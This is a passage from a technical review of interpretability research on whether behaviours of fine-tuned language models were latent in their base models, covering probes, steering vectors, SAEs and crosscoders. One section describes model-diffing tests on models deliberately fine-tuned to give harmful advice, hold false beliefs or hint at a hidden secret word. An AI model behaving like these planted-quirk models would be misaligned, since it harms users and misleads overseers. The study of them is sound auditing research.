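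Distillation rotated the safety direction about as much as it rotated 38 other directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". An angle of 35 degrees is also small in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried models trained with RL alone. Their activations for these prompts had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models' activations (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). When activations change this little, a probe is very likely to keep working, so its success on such a model is weak evidence.

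The base models' representations already separated harmful requests from safe ones, and the separation survived two kinds of fine-tuning. Tsatsos didn't measure whether any of the models refused the requests, or whether refusals depend on this direction.

### What the probe is reading

A probe for harmful requests might only be detecting certain words. To check, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone, using counts of short character sequences instead of activations. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes. On OR-Bench, its AUC was 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes. The smallest advantage, for Llama-3.1-8B, was only 0.03. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench's benign prompts that sound dangerous, but at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. So the base models partly represent whether a request sounds harmful, which is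 not enough to determine what an assistant should refuse.

Even a probe that clearly beats a text classifier may depend little on what the model learned in training. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a large enough collection of random features. In their simulation, a probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from a network with random weights once the network was about 100 units wide. They also probed an image model, DINOv3, for the positions of people and animals in computer-generated scenes. Probes on the trained network explained 88 percent of the variation in position. Probes on an untrained copy explained 33 percent at first, and 66 percent after the researchers tuned the probe's settings.

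An untrained network has learned no behavior that could depend on where the animals are. But it still transforms every input in a way that preserves a good deal of information about it. A probe can therefore succeed on a property that the model doesn't use.

Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest measuring how much of the variation in the activations the property explains. For one kind of DINOv3 activation, the positions explained 18 percent of the variation in the trained network and 2 percent in the untrained one, a much wider relative gap than ordinary probing showed. They ran this test only on vision models, and it underrates a property that a model stores in directions with little variation.

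A linear probe can also fail to detect a property that the model has. Suppose a model stores two yes-or-no features, a and b, as separate numbers, and the property is that exactly one of them is true. No weighted sum of a and b can pick out these cases, because the two that should score high, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the same average score as the two that should score low, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Yet the next layer could easily compute the property. Kutluozen and colleagues mention another cause of failure, superposition, in which a model packs many features into overlapping directions. A linear probe may then miss a feature even though the feature has its own direction.

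### Controls for a probe

An untrained copy of the base model is the most direct control for a claim of latency, because a probe's success on that copy can't come from pretraining. Random labels test how much the probe itself can learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a randomly chosen part of speech and trained probes to predict it from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. ELMo's training couldn't have taught it these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them.

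A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on randomly assigned ones. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have memorized nearly everything by itself. Even the linear probe memorized a lot, so Hewitt and Liang recommend reporting the difference between each probe's two scores.

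In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a word such as "love" always gets the same random label, although it can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task unlike language and rewards memorization. Another design shuffles the real labels among examples that share a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model will succeed at a task, where the shortcut is the position in the text. Shuffling labels within each position keeps that position's success rate but breaks any other link between the labels and the activations. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

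A probe also has to work on data that others collected differently. Tsatsos set a probe's threshold so that it caught 90 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but the same threshold caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A probe that loses this much when the data change is hard to use as evidence about a fine-tuned model, whose activations on the same prompts may be slightly different. If the probe fails on that model, the cause could be the fine-tuning or only a threshold that no longer fits.

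### Having a representation and using it

If a probe passes all these controls, the base model represents the property but may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by removing the information and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a probe, deleted the direction it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

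Probes identified where phrases begin from BERT's activations with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing. When Elazar and colleagues removed this information from the activations that feed BERT's word predictions, the predictions stayed as accurate as before (94.2 percent after removal, 94.0 percent before). Removing detailed parts of speech cut accuracy from 94 to 12 percent. Much of that drop was specific to parts of speech, since deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy at 56 percent. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may still use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the phrase-boundary result applies only to the place where they removed the information.

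Many studies delete only the single direction that a probe found, which usually isn't enough. If a model stores the same fact in two places, deleting one copy breaks the probe but leaves the fact available. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained new probes after such deletions, and the new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy on the task, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3 percent. So a behavior that survives the deletion of one direction may still depend on the information that direction encoded. Repeated removal can also delete too much, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) finds two other methods more precise.

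To test whether a behavior was latent, researchers could find the relevant directions in the base model and remove them from the fine-tuned model. If the behavior disappeared and other abilities remained, the behavior would seem to depend on a representation inherited from the base model. The best-known study of this kind instead adds a direction from the base model to see whether the behavior appears.

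### Backtracking

The simplest recipe for a steering vector is a difference of means:

v = (average activation where the behavior occurs) − (average activation in general)

Averaging over many examples cancels most of the differences unrelated to the behavior. Averaging involves no training, so a vector v taken from the base model contains only what that model computed about the chosen texts. While the model generates text, researchers add α·v to the residual stream at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes several variants, including one that uses a single pair of contrasting prompts.

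Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, applied this method to backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation. GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences in the reasoning model's answers to 300 prompts. The researchers ran these answers through both models and recorded the activations at layer 10, roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence. They then averaged these activations and subtracted the corresponding average for all sentences.

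This produced one vector from the base model and one from the reasoning model. Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack much more, and to about the same degree, but neither made the base model backtrack at all.

The most likely explanation is that the base model already represented something that tends to come before a change of course, and that distillation taught the model to backtrack in response. Ward and colleagues don't know exactly what the direction represents. It might be something like doubt about the current line of reasoning, which would help a base model predict many kinds of text even if it never made the model backtrack.

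They also checked whether the vector simply raised the probability of the word "Wait". When they projected it onto the model's output vocabulary, it didn't favor backtracking words. To see whether any disturbance would have the same effect, they tried random noise, the overall average activation, and vectors from sentences that set up a problem or make a deduction. All of these did clearly worse, although noise made "Wait" somewhat more common.

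The cosine similarity between the base and reasoning vectors was about 0.74, which Ward and colleagues interpret as a sign that both vectors capture the same representation. Two random directions would have a much lower similarity, but Tsatsos found that distillation preserves unrelated directions about as well as the safety direction. The high similarity may therefore show only that distillation left most of the model's internal coordinates in place. Tsatsos also found that a few very large coordinates can dominate cosine similarities between unscaled activations. The steering result is better evidence that the representation matters for backtracking.

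The direction is clearly not the whole mechanism, because it is present to some degree in most of the text, backtracking sometimes occurs without it, and it works poorly as a probe for backtracking. Ward and colleagues suspect that the reasoning model combines several such signals. They studied only one pair of models.

The base model's vector comes from text that the reasoning model wrote, so the prefix problem from likelihood scoring applies here too. The experiment shows that the base model computes this direction when it processes such text, but it may do so much less when it processes text it wrote itself.

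The failure to make the base model backtrack does not show that it lacks the relevant feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several ways in which steering can fail even if a model has the feature. Weak steering may have no effect, strong steering can produce activations that later layers never received in training, and the right strength may differ from one prompt to the next. Ward and colleagues also measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they would have missed a base model that changed course after writing "Actually". On the other hand, Wang and colleagues found no opening that made this same Llama base model reason, although their method worked on Olmo and Qwen models. The steering experiment might turn out differently with an Olmo or Qwen model.

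In the base Llama model, backtracking was latent as an unused representation, but this experiment gave no evidence that it was also latent as a rare output. Ward and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which seems right, because it shows that distillation can build a new behavior partly from something the base model already represented.

### A base model steered by a reasoning model

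If a base model can carry out each step of a solution but doesn't take the steps at the right times, signals from a reasoning model might make it reason. To test this, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. (The paper revises work that first appeared in 2025.)

They first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into types by averaging the activations over each sentence and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The autoencoders used for the final hybrids had only 5 to 15 features, so each feature stood for a common kind of step, such as performing a calculation or breaking a problem into parts.

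Then they trained one steering vector for each type of step. They ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and found the positions where the base model would have written a different token. At these positions, they adjusted the vectors to make the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. Along with the vectors, they trained a small neural network to set the strength of a vector each time it was applied.

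When the hybrid solves a new problem, both models process the text so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the type of step from the reasoning model's activations, the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token. The reasoning model determines where to steer and which vector to use, but it never writes a token on its own.

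Venhoff and colleagues measure how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

For example, on the 500 problems in MATH500, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1 percent, its RL-trained version Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 95.8, and the hybrid scored 81.8. The hybrid therefore recovered 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap between the other two models, or about 60 percent. Average recovery across four RL-trained models and three mathematics benchmarks was about 76 percent, and the hybrids steered only about 5 to 12 percent of their tokens.

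Recovery was much lower for four distilled reasoning models. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 percent, though their listed results for the same three benchmarks average about 8.5. The hybrid for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model gained only 5.4 points on MATH500, compared with 20.7 for the RL version from the same Qwen2.5-32B base. The difference therefore isn't explained by the larger gap that distilled models usually have to close, which lowers the percentage. QwQ-32B, which had SFT on reasoning examples before RL, resembled the distilled models, with about 20 percent recovery.

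Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also changes the reasoning itself. This fits with Huan and colleagues' finding that SFT changed token ranks far more than RL did.

With steering at about one token in ten, a base model with unchanged weights wrote solutions nearly as good as an RL-trained model's on some benchmarks. This hybrid is strong evidence about behavior, but weaker evidence that the base model already represented these kinds of reasoning, because the steering vectors came from training.

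### What the trained vectors may have added

Ward and colleagues averaged the base model's own activations, so anything new in their base vector could only have come from the choice of texts. Venhoff and colleagues optimized their vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens, so those vectors could add something the base model lacked.

A single trained vector can make a model produce long strings of random words, which no one would call latent in the model. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and optimized one input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text almost perfectly. This worked for up to 1,568 tokens from a book and up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. By their measure, a vector for random words supplied about 4,500 bits of information on average. By comparison,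 Wang and colleagues got a base model to reason by choosing among 20 openings, a choice that supplied at most 4.3 bits.

Kuratov and colleagues trained a separate vector for each text, whereas the hybrid uses the same few vectors for every problem. Venhoff and colleagues also tested it on problems left out of training, so the vectors can't have stored the answers. The vectors could have stored general habits, such as a way to lay out a calculation or a tendency to check a result. The network that sets how strongly each vector is applied could store more, since its first layer alone has about 2.6 million weights for Qwen2.5-32B, while even 15 vectors contain only about 77,000 numbers.

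The reasoning model also passes on information while the hybrid is writing. Choosing one of 15 vectors conveys up to 3.9 bits. If a 500-token solution has 60 steered tokens, the choices convey up to 234 bits, and their positions up to about 260 more. Specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10 bits. Judging by the amount of information alone, the steering could therefore convey a correct answer, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors applied now and then can't do so.

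The reasoning model could also help simply by disagreeing with the base model, which signals that the base model's first choice may be wrong. Meng and colleagues found that even where an RL-trained model clearly differs from its base, its preferred token is usually among the base model's top three. Steering away from the first choice in almost any direction might therefore reach the right token fairly often. Venhoff and colleagues still recovered 20 to 28 percent of the gap when they picked one of the trained vectors at random at each disagreement, compared with about 77 percent for the full method on the same two models. A simple control would be to use the base model's second choice at every disagreement, without steering vectors.

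Their other checks also leave open whether the behavior was latent in the base model. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model, so the trained directions matter. But they would matter just as much if training had put new information into them.

Another difficulty is that training a vector for its effect can find a direction whose effect the rest of the activation vector normally counteracts. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied this in *Whose Effect Is It?* by copying activations from one prompt into another. Copying the entire vector just before the output shifts the model's answer exactly as much as changing the prompt would. When they copied only one trained direction of that vector in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model's judgment of a movie review shifted three times as far. The effects of the parts add up very nearly to the effect of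 the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and the trained direction an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2.

The excess mostly disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole vector instead of rewarding a larger effect. Venhoff and colleagues used a loss that rewards larger effects. Their method adds vectors rather than copying activations, so the result doesn't apply exactly, but it is a reason not to assume that the base model normally uses a direction just because it works well. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related illusion, in which an intervention succeeds by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. One could call such a pathway latent, but that is a much weaker claim than that the base model knows how to reason.

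The vectors recovered little of the gap between the base and distilled models, even though they were trained the same way as for the RL-trained models and had a stronger model's solutions to learn from. This is the best argument that the vectors didn't simply install new reasoning. However, an RL-trained model usually stays closer to its base, so the vectors have a smaller gap to close. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models may reflect the limits of their vectors, in which case it would not show that distillation created new kinds of reasoning.

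Researchers can avoid learning from a reasoning model's outputs by training the vectors with RL on the base model's own answers. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), vectors trained this way, with all other weights fixed, improved mathematics scores about as much as full RL in nearly every case. According to the paper, this is direct evidence of latent ability if a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. Experiments by Kuratov and colleagues give good reason to doubt that this assumption holds in general.

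A vector is more convincing evidence when researchers can see what it does. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that an RL-trained vector at the last layer worked mainly by making the response more likely to start with a word such as "To" or "Step". This is much like supplying an opening, as Wang and colleagues did, and letting the base model write the rest of the response.

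An arbitrary behavior would be a useful comparison for the hybrid, as it is for prompts. Researchers could train the same number of vectors, on the same number of examples, to make the base model use an invented cipher. If that worked, the hybrid's success with reasoning would be weak evidence that the reasoning was latent. If the cipher vectors failed but the reasoning vectors still recovered most of the gap in mathematics, it would be much harder to argue that the reasoning vectors had taught the model to reason.

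## Comparing the two models' internals

A probe or a steering vector tests for a property that researchers chose in advance. Model diffing instead compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning to find whatever has changed. If a behavior was latent in the base model, most of the mechanisms behind it should be present in both models, but if fine-tuning created the behavior, some of them should be new. Researchers have compared the models' weights, their activations, and the features that make up the activations.

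### Counting changed weights

The simplest comparison is to subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten released models. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights stayed the same during RL (which here includes DPO and similar methods), compared with 6 to 15 percent during SFT. Most of the ten had already gone through SFT before RL, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through RL applied directly to a base model, and 86 percent of its weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

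Much of the sparsity of RL weight updates comes from rounding, so it is weak evidence that RL adds little to a model. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of the weights have a nonzero gradient at each RL step, so training pushes on nearly all of them. But the model computes with 16-bit copies of its weights, which can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical RL update is about 0.000003, so the copy may not change until some 26 updates have pushed the weight in the same direction. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also traces the sparsity to the conversion to 16 bits, in five RL setups. SFT usually takes larger steps, which cross the rounding threshold more often.

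Mukherjee and colleagues also counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight that doubled from 0.00001 to 0.00002 would count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a threshold that scales with each weight and still finds 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged after RL, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8 percent after SFT. The gap between RL and SFT is therefore real, though part of it reflects step size.

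A small share of changed weights can still be a large number. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, so 14 percent of them is about 94 billion. The changes also spread across nearly every weight matrix. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the changes had more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank, so they could affect how a matrix responds to almost any direction of input.

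Small changes can also add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, each +1 or −1, with weights of size 0.02 and random signs. The sum typically has a magnitude of about 0.02 × √4096, or 1.3. If a tenth of the weights change by 0.005 each, always in the direction that raises the sum for one particular set of inputs, that sum rises by about 2, although the weight vector has moved by only 8 percent of its original length. Training selects changes for their effect, so they are much more likely to line up like this than random changes are.

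*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that fine-tuning runs that moved the weights a similar distance had very different effects on a model's general abilities. The number of changed weights, or the distance they moved, therefore can't show whether a behavior was latent.

### Subtracting activations

Researchers can study the models' processing more directly by running the same text through both and comparing the activations, often by cosine similarity. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, the RL-trained models' activations on safety prompts were almost identical to their base models' by this measure, while the distilled models had average similarities of 0.79 to 0.96.

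One of those RL models was Qwen2.5-32B trained with SimpleRL. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, SimpleRL training roughly tripled the same base model's accuracy on competition mathematics. The activations of the base and RL models might differ more on mathematics problems than on safety prompts, but nearly identical activations on one kind of text don't imply nearly identical abilities.

Cosine similarity is also insensitive to small additions. If an activation vector has length 100 and fine-tuning adds a perpendicular component of length 5, the similarity is still 0.999. That component might have a large effect on the next layer if the layer's weights respond strongly to its direction. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a small instruction-tuned Gemma model on four tasks and found that the raw activations kept almost the same direction while the features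 within them changed considerably.

### Reading the fine-tuned model with the base model's features

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features in a model's activations. The SAE learns a long list of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as Python code. An SAE trained only on the base model can reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations only from the base model's features. If the reconstruction is good, those features may be enough to account for the fine-tuned model's activations.

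Kissane and colleagues tried this in 2024, and Tsatsos summarizes the results. They replaced one layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text:

loss recovered = (loss with the layer zeroed − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the layer zeroed − normal loss)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model recovered 98.85 percent, compared with 99.01 percent for one trained on the chat model. But on Gemma v1 2B, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly, so SAEs don't always transfer from base to chat models.

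The Mistral figures look nearly perfect partly because zeroing a layer raised the loss so much, from 1.70 to 10.37, that even a reconstruction that raised it by 0.10 recovered almost 99 percent of the loss. By contrast, the base SAE explained 61 percent of the variance in the activations and the chat SAE 69 percent. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found a similar discrepancy for Gemma 2 and suggested that fine-tuning may mostly reweight old features but also add some chat-specific ones that hardly affect next-token prediction. An SAE without these new features would reconstruct the activations less accurately, with little effect on the loss.

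In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching the base model's input from web text to chat text increased the variance the SAEs left unexplained by about 5 percent. Switching from the base model to the chat model then added only another 2 to 3 percent. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

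Galichin and colleagues then looked at the roughly one in seven tokens for which the base and chat activations differed most. The SAE's reconstruction error for the chat model's activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models' activations, so the base features captured part of what had changed. But of all the features active in either model at a given token, only 10 to 50 percent were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps the features but changes when they activate.

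Feature drift has elements of both elicitation and creation, because the base model already has the feature but fine-tuning teaches it to use that feature in a new context. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction is similarly ambiguous, since the base model represented it but only the distilled model used it to backtrack.

### Crosscoders

An SAE trained on the base model cannot represent a feature that is new in the fine-tuned model, so the feature can appear only as part of the reconstruction error. A crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey and colleagues in 2024, learns a single set of features from both models at once. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) explains how crosscoders work and where they can go wrong.

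For each token, the crosscoder's encoder takes in both models' activations and produces a single set of feature strengths, fⱼ, most of which are zero. Two decoders then use these strengths to reconstruct each model's activation:

base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ · bⱼ + a constant

chat activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ · cⱼ + a constant

Feature j has the direction bⱼ in the base model and cⱼ in the chat model. If only the chat model needs the feature, training has no reason to make bⱼ long. The relative norm difference compares the two lengths:

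Δⱼ = ½ · (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖))

A feature's score is 0 if only the base model uses it, ½ if both models use it equally, and 1 if only the chat model uses it. Minder and colleagues label features that score at least 0.9 "chat-only" and those that score between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared".

### Why a "chat-only" feature may exist in the base model

Crosscoders need some way to keep most feature strengths at zero. The original version adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error, proportional to

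Σⱼ fⱼ · (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

This penalty can make a feature look chat-only when the base model has it too. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat activation and 0.3 to the base activation, and the penalty is 0.6 per unit of length. Representing the feature fully in the base decoder adds a penalty of 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, while leaving it out adds a squared error of only 0.3², or 0.09. The best length for bⱼ is exactly zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. The relative norm difference is then 1, although the true lengths would give 0.85.

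The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one only for the chat model and one only for the base model. The L1 penalty for the pair is ‖cⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖, the same as for a single shared feature, so training doesn't favor the single feature. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling ("latent" is their word for a feature). They found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

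Latent scaling can detect both problems. It takes a chat-only feature's direction in the chat model and finds the multiplier β that gives β · fⱼ · cⱼ the best least-squares fit to the base model's activations. It then finds the multiplier for the chat model's activations in the same way and divides the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it about equally.

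Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and on the reconstruction error shows which problem occurred. The missing feature appears in the error after complete shrinkage and in the reconstruction after latent decoupling, in which other features take its place.

Minder and colleagues applied this to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder labeled 3,176 features chat-only, but most of them failed the test. Counting all of them would therefore have greatly exaggerated how many features fine-tuning had created.

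They then trained a crosscoder with a BatchTopK loss, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. This loss doesn't penalize a direction's length, so it doesn't push useful base directions toward zero. It also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because the pair would take up two of the limited places. This crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed the test.

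### The features that survive

Many of the surviving features have clear meanings. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" but only 16 for "When are people scared?" Another responds when the user states something false. Others detect jokes, missing information, requests for a particular length of answer, and reasons to refuse, with separate features for harmful instructions and for stereotypes.

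To test whether these features matter, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the more chat-specific half of the features reduced the divergence by 50 percent, while the less chat-specific half reduced it by 6 percent. Using all the features reduced it by 78 percent over these tokens but only 59 percent over full responses. For full responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as its features. A crosscoder's list of features is therefore incomplete, and the missing part could contain mechanisms already in the base model or new ones.

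About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers of the chat format. An ordinary base model's training data contains few of these markers, if any, so a feature that depends on them could look new only because the format is unfamiliar. The same base model might still represent a question about feelings when it appears in an interview transcript. Comparing the two models on transcripts without special markers would help distinguish an unfamiliar format from a missing concept.

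Feature drift can also cause a crosscoder to misclassify an old feature as new. Suppose the base model has a feature for danger that is active in crime stories, and fine-tuning makes it active at the end of a harmful request as well. At that token the feature is active only in the chat model, so a crosscoder trained mostly on chat text may classify it as chat-only. An SAE trained on the base model would already include the feature's direction, which would show that the feature is old. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that activates in new places.

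To check whether a chat-only direction is new, researchers could compare it with the features of an SAE trained on the base model's activations over a wide range of text. If a feature matches closely, they can look at what activates it in the base model. If none does, the direction is more likely to be new, although the SAE may have missed a matching feature.

### The bias toward shared features

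Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling make shared features look new, but these methods also make new features hard to find. SAEs and crosscoders learn by reducing their average reconstruction error, and frequently active features reduce it most. Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature that is active on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 10 percent of the activation's variance on those tokens. Leaving it out increases the unexplained variance by only 0.01 percentage points on average, too little to notice among the other changes that Galichin and colleagues measured. The feature could still have a large effect on behavior if it determines whether the model gives dangerous advice.

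Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that this bias is especially strong after narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior in a small area. A crosscoder has a limited number of active features, and nearly all of them are common ones that both models share. Finding that most features are shared is therefore weak evidence of elicitation, because the method would tend to give this result even if fine-tuning had added something important. This applies to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, which uses a crosscoder and concludes that SFT repurposes reasoning features the base model already had. That may be true, but the study would need to show that its crosscoder could have found a new feature.

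Kassem and colleagues modify the crosscoder to focus on differences between the two models. They reserve 80 percent of its features for what changes between the models and add a loss that trains only these features to predict the difference between the two models' activations. They also have each model write half of a set of responses to general prompts, then run all the responses through both models. The fine-tuned model's responses should contain more of the changed behavior than ordinary text does.

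Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have known quirks. Two had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice after narrow training, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. For each model, they took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version and counted a success if steering with one of them changed the behavior and the text that most strongly activated that feature made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier method that reserves some features for what the models share succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on fewer.

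A method designed to find differences might find them where none exist. To check for this, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy. On their version of the relative norm measure, 0.5 means that a feature is equally strong in both models, and every feature reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506. They didn't run the harder control of comparing two models that differ only in harmless ways, such as two runs of the same fine-tuning with different random seeds.

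They also steered the starting models with the features they had found. In several cases, a starting model then showed the fine-tuned behavior, which they interpret as a latent capability. Several of these "base" models, including the Llama and Gemma ones, had already been instruction-tuned. The false facts give good reason to doubt this interpretation of the steering results. One fine-tuned model had learned that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The starting model correctly rejected this claim but endorsed it when steered.

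The starting model is very unlikely to have believed this, but it already knew about ovens and temperatures and could agree with a statement, so the added direction needed to supply very little. Steering can therefore succeed even when the specific content came from fine-tuning. The cat experiment had a more limited result. Steering made the starting model express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants, so the model seems to have had the broad concept but not the specific preference for cats.

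### Refusal before and after training

Several results point to structure related to refusing harmful requests in base models, even though these models mostly continue whatever text they receive and refusal seems to come from post-training. Tsatsos cites work by Arditi and colleagues and by Kissane and colleagues that found such structure, and the base models' probes for harmful requests still worked after fine-tuning. Base models also produce refusals, though rarely. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave three base models harmless prompts that sounded alarming. A search for typical refusal phrases flagged 0.4 percent of responses from Gemma-2-9B, 6.0 percent from Llama-3.1-8B and 17.2 percent from Qwen3-8B.

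Galichin and colleagues tried to reconstruct a chat model's refusal direction, which controls whether the model refuses, from the base model's features. They computed the direction in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then picked the 64 base features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model. The best combination of these features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Adding that combination to the chat model's activations made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. When they instead picked the 64 features by their activity in the base model, the similarity was 0.34, and the chat model refused less than 5 percent of the requests. Only five features appeared in both sets.

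Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed existing features. The evidence supports this for only part of the mechanism, because a similarity of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for about 26 percent of the direction's squared length (0.51²). The rest could come from other base features or from something new. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a complete base SAE for a Gemma model reconstructed most, but not all, of the refusal direction, with a similarity of 0.86. The same SAE reached 0.98 after further training on chat data.

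An SAE with tens of thousands of features can also approximate many directions that the model never uses, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the base model combined the features in this way. Reconstructing arbitrary directions of the same length would be a useful comparison.

Training can affect how a model's parts fit together even if those parts come from the base model. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train the same three base models to refuse: SFT, SFT with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected responses. The training data were closely matched, though not identical. In all three model families, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning.

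They also tested which components affected refusal by copying activations between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama, a single attention head, which moves information between tokens, had the largest effect after plain SFT. After SFT with reasoning, an MLP block, which processes each token separately, had the largest effect, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects after all three methods.

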